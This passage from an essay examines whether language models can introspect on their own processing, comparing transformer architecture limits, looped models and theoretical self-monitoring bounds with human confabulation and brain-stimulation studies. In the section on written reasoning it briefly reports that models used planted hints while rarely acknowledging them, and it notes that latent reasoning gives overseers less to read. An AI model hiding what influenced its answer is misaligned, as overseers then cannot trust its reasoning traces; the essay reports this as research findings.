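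What a loop can reveal therefore depends on which parts of the system it reads. Programmers choose those parts in ordinary software. Phone operating systems, for example, can report how much memory they are using but can't answer most other questions about how they are running. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, remarks that this is just a choice their programmers made. Nobody made a comparable choice for a language model's thoughts, but the transformer design fixes which states each layer can read.

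### What each layer can read

A transformer already has loops of a kind, since its processing of each token depends partly on its processing of earlier ones. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how far these loops reach.

While the model processes one token, information moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 20 can't read layer 40, which hasn't run yet. Attention heads can also read stored states from earlier tokens, but a state that one layer produced is available only to the layers above it. At token *t* and layer ℓ, the model can read these earlier states:

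{(*t′*, ℓ′) : *t′* < *t* and ℓ′ < ℓ}

Here *t′* is an earlier token and ℓ′ a lower layer. Suppose the model with the holiday letter has 64 layers. If its danger state forms in layer 20 at the word "lake", layers 21 to 64 can read that state at every later token. If it forms in layer 60, only four layers can. Wang and colleagues call such states "depth-frozen" because they stay in memory but can't return to the bottom of the network for more processing. The model doesn't store the top layer's output, and only the chosen word goes back to the bottom.

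To report a state, a model has to detect it, identify it and put it into words, which probably takes several layers. A thought that forms in the last layers leaves few for this. The loops do work to some extent, since the Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* detected traces of concepts that researchers had injected at earlier tokens. But a faster chip would run the same layers in the same order, and each layer could read only what it could read before.

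### How much fits into a word

The path through the chosen word is extremely narrow. OLMo 3 32B, the model that Rubin and colleagues tested, has 64 layers, and each passes on 5,120 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the states for a single token come to:

64 × 5,120 = 327,680 numbers
327,680 × 16 = 5,242,880 bits

A written token carries at most log₂ *V* bits, where *V* is the vocabulary size. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) puts this at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. Writing out the complete states behind one token would therefore take about 308,000 tokens (5,242,880 bits at 17 bits per token), which is longer than most novels.

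The model would also have to process each token of that record, which would produce another 5.2 million bits of states. If it tried to write a complete record of its processing, it would fall about 308,000 tokens further behind with every token it wrote. Faster hardware wouldn't help it catch up, because the writing and the processing would speed up equally.

This step also discards most of what the top layer computes. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a written token with 40,960 bits for one state of 2,560 numbers, roughly 2,700 times as many. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), the lost information can include several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which is right.

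These figures limit what a model can write but not what it can access internally, because attention heads read stored states without turning them into words. The figures also apply only to a literal copy of the activations. Someone who has the weights and the text can recompute the activations without a written record.

A useful report can be very short. Identifying one of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which in theory fits in a single token. Even in ordinary language, "head 11 in layer 20" takes only a few tokens. So a model's failure to name the head behind a thought can't be due to a lack of space in its answer.

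### Sending back more than a word

Some researchers have widened the loop so that it carries more than the chosen word. *The Weight of Silence* describes a method called Coconut, in which the model skips choosing a word for some of its reasoning steps and feeds its final state straight back in as the next input. Wang and colleagues keep the word and combine it with the top layer's state. The word controls how much of each number in a transformed version of that state gets through.

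With this change, every layer can use the fully processed results of earlier tokens, with less than 1% more computation per token. Wang and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights. These matched or came close to standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning, presumably because they could keep intermediate results in the state they fed back.

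The tests covered language, mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether the models became better at describing themselves. A wider loop would at least send a thought formed in the late layers through all the layers again, so the model might be able to report it. But the state fed back still doesn't show which head contributed what. Shorter written reasoning also gives people less to read when they check the model.

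### Does written reasoning help?

Most current models get their extra loops by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether this improves a model's knowledge of itself, using a text game played by 28 models and ten people.

In the game, the player is in a room where people move objects between containers, leave and come back. In one task, the player must say at the end what is in a container. A player who left before the others may have missed a change and should give up half a point to ask a teammate. A player who saw the last move should pass. A player who always made the same choice would be right half the time.

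Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than that, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. The newest models matched people at working out what *other* players knew, so they were not failing at the game in general. With written reasoning, several recent models also reached human level on the task about themselves.

So written reasoning can improve one kind of self-knowledge. But the model only has to work out from the story whether its character saw the last move, and it often does so by copying parts of the story into its reasoning and rereading them. This doesn't count as introspection by Lindsey's internality criterion. The task also doesn't test what the model knows about how it processed the story.

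A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of that processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A longer trace lets a model do more work on a problem, but what it writes still depends on what it was trained to write.

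### Running the layers again

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next token. The larger version of Ouro, an open model, has 2.6 billion weights and 48 layers, which it normally runs four times. Looping looks promising for self-checking because layer 5 on the second loop can use what layer 40 contributed on the first.

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested the idea on Ouro models with one to eight loops. They asked the models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether replies to users were safe, and they trained linear probes to make the same judgments from the models' activations. With more loops, the models' judgments improved and the gap between models and probes narrowed, though partly because the probes got worse.

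They also repeated Lindsey's experiment with 50 concepts, injecting them into each loop in turn. Models with more loops noticed more injections overall, even after the researchers subtracted false alarms. But the models noticed an injection more often the closer it was to the final loop, and they named the concept better only when the injection was in the final loop. If each loop inspected the one before, early injections should have been easier to report, because more loops would have had a chance to inspect them.

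*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) suggests an explanation. Ouro's later loops recompute what earlier loops produced rather than simply storing it, so they recover from an early intervention. If this also happens with injected concepts, extra loops repair the disturbance and remove the evidence of it before the model answers. Huginn, a looped model with a different design, keeps some content through all its later loops without putting it into words, but its output depends on receiving the original input again on every loop.

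Extra loops may also stop adding anything after a while. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a cycle in which each loop repeats the same series of activation states.

Looping can make some information in a model's activations easier for outside probes to read. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on an Ouro model's activations to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probes were right 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing.

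Kirin also looked for early signs of whether an answer would be right. A probe scored runs on logic questions using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe scored a run that would succeed above one that would fail 75.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the model's confidence in its own words. Part of the probe's success may reflect the difficulty of the question, but when both runs were attempts at the same question, it still scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

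Kirin did not test whether Ouro itself uses this information, and every attempt to improve the model's answers with it failed. A fine-tuned language model that read only the same 48 tokens of text predicted success about as well as the probe, which means much of the information was also in the text. So far, the evidence on looped models doesn't show that a model gains access to its own processing just by repeating it. That evidence comes from small models, mostly of one family, and a different kind of training might give better results.

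### Do bigger models know themselves better?

Larger models do better on some tests. Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at two different strengths and asked models that hadn't been trained for the task which injection was stronger. With abstract concepts, Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion weights were right roughly 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. The most capable Claude models also did best in Lindsey's experiments.

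In other tests, size matters only with training. Shenoy and colleagues trained Qwen models to report habits they had picked up. After this training, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, reported 37.7% of its habits, and one with 14 billion reported 77.3%. Without it, models of every size reported fewer than 10%. Ackerman found that models with greater general ability did no better on the self-knowledge task when they couldn't write out their reasoning.

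For naming components, size has a drawback as well, because a larger model usually has more heads to tell apart.

### No room for a complete copy

Even if a machine had much better loops than these, connected to every one of its parts, some limits would remain however fast it ran. The simplest limit is a matter of counting.

A machine with *N* bits of memory can't give each of its possible states a different description using fewer than *N* of those bits. With three bits, for example, the memory can be in 2³ = 8 states, but a two-bit description can take only 2² = 4 forms, so some states must share a description. A description that distinguished every state would fill the entire memory and leave no room for other work. Kleene's theorem doesn't remove this limit, because it concerns a program's fixed text, not the changing contents of its memory.

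A machine could use half its memory to keep an up-to-date copy of the working data in the other half. As long as the copying worked, the copy would contain the machine's full working state. But this would leave only half the memory for work, and the machine couldn't tell from the copy alone that the copying had failed.

*The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves a similar limit for physical systems: no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance is involved. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, calls this Breuer's theorem and explains the classical case. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system, so some states of the whole look the same to it.

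Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that every observer has some yes-or-no properties that it can't observe perfectly. As a rough analogy, a lamp can't signal that it is off by lighting up, because it would then be on, but a second lamp could light up to signal that the first is off. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) also derives limits on what a device can infer, based on the fact that the device is part of the physical system it is making inferences about.

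These results rule out a machine having an exact and complete account of its own present state, but they don't prevent it from knowing a great deal about itself. Answering "Which head moved the danger signal?" requires only a tiny part of such an account. A machine that can't tell all its possible states apart may still be able to tell that tube 312 has failed.

### Watching the watchers

A monitor that reads every head in a network doesn't report on its own workings. A designer could add a second monitor to check the first, but however many monitors the designer adds this way, nothing checks the last one. Likewise, in 3-Lisp's tower of interpreters, nothing inspects the highest level the computer has created.

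Two monitors could watch each other instead, so that no part went unwatched. They couldn't both keep complete records, because each record would have to contain the other, which would itself contain a copy of the first. But each could easily check whether the other was still running and whether its last few reports made sense. So the regress rules out complete self-monitoring, but a system can still check any particular part of itself. A fault that affected both monitors in the same way could still go unnoticed.

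### Predicting one's own decisions

Even a system that simulates itself very quickly can't always know its decision in advance, although prediction is where speed seems most useful. For example, a program can be written to get a prediction of whether it will press a button, then do the opposite. No prediction that this program receives in time can be right, however fast or sophisticated the predictor is.

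Lloyd gives a more general proof, based on earlier work by Alan Turing and others. Lloyd considers "deciders", which are programs that answer yes or no, and counts a failure to answer within a time limit *T* as a no. Imagine a table of all of them, with a numbered row for each decider and a numbered column for each question:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
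| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Suppose some method could work out any entry in this table within the time limit. A new decider could use it to look up the bold entries and give the opposite answers, here no, yes and no. Since the new decider also answers in time, it must have its own row in the full table. But in the column with its own number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than *T*. Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than "simply to be yourself".

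A faster computer outside the system can avoid this limit. Lloyd accepts that a fast enough simulation of a brain could reach a decision before the brain did. The problem returns if the brain learns of the prediction and can react to it, because the simulation then has to take its own output into account.

The proof also leaves some decisions predictable. Lloyd used to study the menu at a favourite restaurant for a long time and then always order the same dish, as his wife knew he would. The proof also concerns decisions that a system hasn't made yet, whereas tracing a thought means finding the cause of something that has already happened. A program that always defies predictions can still keep an accurate log of which subroutine made each decision.

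### When checking changes the result

A check can also disturb what it measures. Programmers sometimes add a print command to find a bug, and the bug disappears because the command changes the program's timing. A faster loop can make this worse because it interferes more often.

Transformers have an advantage here. Their attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so a question at the end of the holiday letter adds new activations without changing those at "lake". If the question comes before the letter, it may change how the model processes the whole text, and the model might then look for danger because somebody asked about it. An experimenter who wants to know what the model would have done without the question should therefore ask it after the letter.

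Even then, the answer comes from new processing that the question triggers. The old states are intact, but the model may read them selectively or confuse them with its reaction to the question. A researcher can compare the answer with the original activations if the software saves them before anyone asks.

### Summaries and snapshots

All these limits apply to complete, immediate or infallible self-knowledge, so a designer can avoid most of them by settling for less than that. A summary can keep only the facts that matter for a repair. A monitor can watch a few components closely and move on to others later, though it may miss a brief event elsewhere. A system can also save a copy of its state and study it afterwards. The copy describes a past state and can be stored separately, so it doesn't have to contain the process that studies it.

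Saving the state of a system at a single moment is hard when its parts run independently. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One picture can't capture the whole scene, and the photographers can't make the birds keep still, so they have to combine several pictures taken at slightly different times.

Combining them carelessly gives impossible results. Chandy and Lamport describe two programs that pass a single token back and forth, like a relay baton. Suppose a recorder saves the state of one program while it is holding the baton, and saves the state of the channel between them a moment later, when the baton is on its way. The combined record will show two batons. Their solution uses special messages called markers:

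1. A program saves its own state and immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels, before any further messages.
2. A program that receives its first marker saves its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends markers of its own.
3. A program that has already saved its state keeps a list of the messages arriving on each other channel until a marker arrives there. The list is the recorded state of that channel.

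The programs keep working normally during the recording. The combined state may never have occurred, but the system could have passed through it on the way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. The snapshot can therefore reliably detect conditions that never end once they begin, such as a deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is still deadlocked when the recording finishes.

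A passing thought is not such a condition, so this kind of snapshot could show a combination of activities that never occurred together. This hardly matters for a single language model, because the software can save the activations exactly as it computes them, using about 0.66 megabytes per token for a model of OLMo's size. It matters more for a team of AI agents on separate computers. A snapshot could show that two agents were stuck waiting for each other, but the developer would need an ordered log of their messages to find out which agent first had an idea.

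Speed helps once a recording exists, because a faster machine can finish the patching runs sooner. More loops help too if they run in parallel and each tests different heads.

### A loop that could name a head

A loop for naming components could be quite small. The software that runs a model already computes every head's output. For each token, it could estimate which ten heads contributed most to the chosen word and give the model a list. Identifying ten heads out of 1,024 takes at most 100 bits, or about six tokens at the theoretical limit. The model could then answer questions about its heads much as the Python program named the routine that had called it.

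This list would give the model the connection it lacks today, though anyone else with access to the list could use it just as well. It would show which heads had contributed to the word, but the model would still have to use patching to find out whether the word depended on them. The list would always be slightly out of date, because the heads that read it could appear only in the next list.

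## How does this compare with what people know of their own brains?

A language model with a list of its busiest attention heads would know something about its parts that people can't sense about their own neurons. But people do explain their choices with great confidence, and psychologists have spent half a century checking those explanations.

### Reasons for choosing stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

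In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, these cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

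Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't look up how they reached a choice. They work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it. If so, an outsider should be able to explain the choice just as well, and Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a job applicant, judged her in four ways, and said how much certain facts had influenced them, such as her good looks or a cup of coffee she had spilled. The researchers varied these facts between participants, so they could measure the real effects. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such facts would have. These are the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

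| Judgment | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. But the outsiders were right too, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song and colleagues set much the same test for language models 48 years later.

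The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And the effects appear only in averages. Since 10% of students gave the expected answer without a cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway, and they may have been right when they said they chose the brand because it was famous.

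People don't always invent a reason. Nisbett and Wilson repeat an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which someone gives their mother's maiden name and, when asked how they came up with it, can say only that it came to them. People seem to invent reasons mostly when a plausible explanation is available. The same may be true of Claude, which had a schoolbook explanation of addition available.

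### Defending a choice they did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed because many people cited it but no research programme continued it. They had tried to start one with an experiment that detects when individuals claim to know more about their own minds than they can.

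Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different.

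Some participants praised features found only in the face they had not chosen. Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. But a few participants described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. It is harder to rule out that people knew why they preferred a face and then forgot which face it was. In that case, the experiment would show that people remember unimportant choices poorly and readily make up reasons, but not that their introspection failed when they chose. Explanations of real choices also aren't necessarily false just because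 invented ones sound the same.

Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" was rather similar, since it gave Claude an answer it had not chosen. Claude usually disowned the word, whereas people usually accepted a face they had not chosen. This doesn't mean that Claude knows itself better, because an unrelated word is much easier to notice than a different stranger's face.

### Explaining the other hemisphere's choice

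Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and processes what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. The left half usually controls speech.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a test of a split-brain patient, known as P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which produced his speech, had not seen any snow. When they asked P.S. about his choices, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean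 out the chicken shed.

This is a real-life example of Dennett's press secretary. The part of P.S.'s brain that answered had no information about the snow, so it based its explanation on the chicken and the sight of P.S.'s left hand on a shovel. Unlike the shoppers' mistake, this one can be explained by a known gap in the brain's wiring.

Few people have had this operation, and years of seizures may already have changed their brains. P.S. was also unusual because his right hemisphere could understand a good deal of language. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two other patients could say where a shape was anywhere in their field of view and point to it with either hand, but couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides. So cutting the fibres doesn't always deprive the speaking half of as much information as it did in the shovel test. Nobody knows how often people with intact brains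 explain themselves in the same way.

### Knowing when an answer is probably wrong

People are better at judging how likely they are to be right. Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested this in *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010). They showed 32 people two quick displays of striped patches and asked which display contained a patch that stood out. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

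A person with no insight would be just as confident when wrong as when right. Most participants were more confident when right, but some had much better insight than others, even though they were equally good at the task. Those with better insight tended to have more grey matter in a region at the front of the brain.

Outsiders can't easily match this by applying a general theory, because the task stayed about equally hard throughout. They might do fairly well by watching for hesitation, and the participants may have used the same clue about themselves. Confidence is still a useful summary of something going on inside, but it is only one number, like the position rating that Dennett's chess routine passes to its executive. A participant who rates an answer 2 out of 6 learns nothing about which brain cells produced that uncertainty. Ferrara's Qwen model showed a faint version of the participants'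 ability in its confidence ratings.

### Do people interpret themselves or look inside?

Philosophers disagree about how to explain this mixture of success and failure. Peter Carruthers argues in *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009) that people learn about their own judgments and decisions with the same faculty they use to understand others. They use it to interpret their behaviour, their situation, and what their senses and imagination supply, including inner speech, but it gives them no direct access to their decisions. Someone who hears "better take an umbrella" in their head concludes that they have decided to take one. Such conclusions are usually right, because people have far more evidence about themselves than about anyone else. On this view, mistakes such as those in the stocking and shovel studies come from the same process that normally produces correct answers.

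In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that people know their own minds more directly, through a simple monitoring mechanism. If a person believes that it is raining, the mechanism copies the belief, adds "I believe that" to the front, and stores the result as a new belief, without any interpretation. They accept that people are often wrong about why they did something, because explaining behaviour requires a theory. But they see no reason to conclude that people are also wrong about what they believe or want.

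Nisbett and Wilson's results fit both views, since both predict mistakes about causes. The face experiment looks harder for Nichols and Stich to explain, because the participants were wrong about which face they had preferred. But Nichols and Stich can reply that the mechanism worked when the participants made the choice and that memory failed afterwards.

Eric Schwitzgebel has doubts about something that Carruthers leaves largely alone, which is people's knowledge of their current experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make large mistakes about it even when they are calm and paying attention. Many think, for example, that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. Anyone can check this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving an unfamiliar playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before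 its suit is readable. (A critic could reply that the test measures what the eyes can pick up, not how the scene seems to the person looking at it.)

Which account is right hardly matters to whether people can tell which parts of their brains produce their thoughts. Even the mechanism Nichols and Stich propose, which allows for the most introspection, copies only the content of a belief. It lets a person report "I believe that it is raining" but not identify the cells that hold the belief.

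### No feeling for neurons

Aristotle believed that thought took place in the heart and that the brain cooled the blood. He was a careful observer and could introspect as well as anyone, but he did not learn from introspection even which organ he thought with.

People learned about neurons by looking at dead tissue. In 1873, Camillo Golgi found a way to stain a few nerve cells black while leaving their neighbours clear, which made single cells visible under a microscope. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the method to argue that the nervous system consists of separate cells. Golgi believed that the fibres formed one continuous net, and the two men still disagreed when they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Neither could settle the question by introspection, even though both presumably had separate neurons in their own brains.

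A person can easily locate a pain in the toe, but the brain's own tissue sends no such signals because it has no pain receptors. (A headache comes from surrounding membranes and blood vessels.) Surgeons can therefore numb only the scalp and skull, operate on an awake patient's brain, and ask what the patient feels.

### Feelings that come from an electrode

From the 1930s, the surgeon Wilder Penfield used a weak current to explore the brains of epilepsy patients during such operations. The textbook page *Brain Stimulation* quotes a patient who told him, "my leg moved itself." According to PBS's *Probe the Brain*, another patient heard a familiar song so clearly that she thought someone was playing it in the operating room. Both patients noticed the effect of the current, but the second thought it came from outside her head.

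Fried and colleagues (1991), in *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Supplementary Motor Cortex*, stimulated 299 sites in the brains of 13 patients, using electrodes left in place for several days after surgery. Most of the sites were in an area that helps to prepare movements. At 15 sites, in four patients, the current produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six others, patients felt a movement that didn't occur. A stronger current sometimes caused a real movement, but not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. At one site, a weak current gave a patient an urge to move the right leg inward, and a slightly stronger one turned the right shoulder.

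Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated two brain regions in seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a desire to move. National Geographic's *Electrical Stimulation Produces Feelings of Free Will* quotes one who "felt a desire to lick my lips" and notes that, unlike Fried's patients, these patients felt that the desire was their own. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved.

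Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Premotor Cortex Shuts Down Awareness*, had patients turn a handle with one hand and say "OK" while all was well or "STOP" if they had difficulty. In eight of nine usable trials, stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but the patient kept saying "OK". Stimulating an area that processes touch also stopped the hand, but patients then always said "STOP". Fornia and colleagues think the premotor cortex compares the intended movement with the actual one, and that when this comparison fails, the person reports the intended movement. They tested few sites and included no trials with fake stimulation. Zou and colleagues made a comparable intervention in language models by resetting the gate heads, after which the models often reported that nothing had happened.

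In all these studies the patients talked about legs, lips, hands and songs, but did not describe the patch of brain beneath the electrode. The surgeon had to supply that information. The experiments also don't show how well people can tell a planted wish from one of their own. *Free Will Debates* criticizes the lack of a test for this, which would be easy to run by mixing real and fake stimulation with movements the patient chose freely.

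### Controlling one neuron

People can even control a neuron without being able to find it. In *On-line, Voluntary Control of Human Temporal Lobe Neurons*, Cerf and colleagues (2010) worked with 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains. In each patient, they found four neurons that each responded to a different picture, such as one of Marilyn Monroe. They then showed the patient two of the pictures blended together and asked them to bring out one by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the blend ten times a second according to how fast the neurons were firing.

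*An Extension of the Localist Representation Theory* reports that the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%). The other trials ended with the wrong picture or ran out of time. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, some patients just thought about the picture, while others repeated the name aloud or concentrated on a detail. None of these strategies requires knowing which cell is involved. A patient who thinks about Monroe activates the Monroe neuron as anyone does, along with many other cells that the electrodes don't reach.

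*Volitional Control of Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Patel, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that did not rely on a familiar picture. The researchers chose each neuron for its clear signal, regardless of what it responded to, and made its firing rate move a red square up and down a screen. Eleven patients tried to lift the square above a line without being told how. Each trial lasted until they succeeded, so they could succeed through a chance burst of firing. But in 10 of 17 sessions, each with a different neuron, the neuron's firing rate rose during the session, while most of the neighbouring neurons recorded did not show the same rise. In the other seven sessions, the neighbours became slightly more active instead, without the patients knowing it.

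The square showed the patients the neuron's activity, which they could not feel. It worked like the sensor on tube 312, except that the signal left the head and came back in through the eyes. The patients still didn't learn, or need to learn, where the neuron was or what it normally did.

### People and language models compared

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sensors | Nerves report on skin, muscles and organs, but not on single neurons | Later layers read what earlier ones wrote, but without labels for heads or neurons |
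| Reports of content | Usually good for everyday thoughts, disputed for details of experience | Good for some active concepts, unreliable for planted ones |
| Reports of process | Often a plausible theory that an observer could supply | Often a plausible theory, such as carrying the one |
| Sense of location | Good for a toe, absent for a thought in the brain | Often good for a sentence in the prompt, not shown for a layer or head |
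| Outside records | Electrodes on a few dozen cells, or scans that blur huge numbers together | Every activation, if the developer saves them |
| Repeatability | Nobody can put a person back into an earlier state | The same text and weights give almost exactly the same activations |
| Access to one's own blueprint | No complete wiring map of a human brain exists | The weights are in a file, which a chatbot normally can't open |

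People and models both lack inner sensors, and models did not get this from people. Human writing might teach a model not to *talk* about its attention heads, but the residual stream lacks labels because of the transformer's design. Evolution probably didn't favour such sensors for much the same reason that training doesn't. An animal needs to notice injuries and predators to survive, and noticing one active cell wouldn't help it do that.

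The likeness between Claude's explanations and people's is weaker evidence of anything general. Claude's account of carrying resembles the shoppers' accounts of stockings, but it probably came from human explanations in the training text. Claude therefore can't serve as an independent example of a mind that confabulates, unless a model trained on text without such explanations turns out to make them up anyway. But Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also take many of their theories about themselves from their culture. A child who hears that people enjoy parties because of the company will later give that reason, even if the child enjoyed the party for a different one.

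The last three rows differ much more. A model's activations are digital numbers, so a researcher can copy them exactly and restart the model from the copy. A brain's state includes voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously, and no instrument can record more than a tiny part of them. Patel and colleagues recorded about 50 neurons per session, out of more than 80 billion.

This lets a researcher check an explanation of a single choice. Nisbett and Wilson could not ask a shopper to choose again with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first time, so they had to rely on averages. A researcher can show a model four similar products in all 24 possible orders, starting each time from the same saved state, and see whether position decided this particular choice. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote that proving people could *never* report a process accurately would require artificial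 steps, such as interrupting the process while it was occurring. A researcher can stop a language model between any two layers and read the numbers there without asking the model anything.
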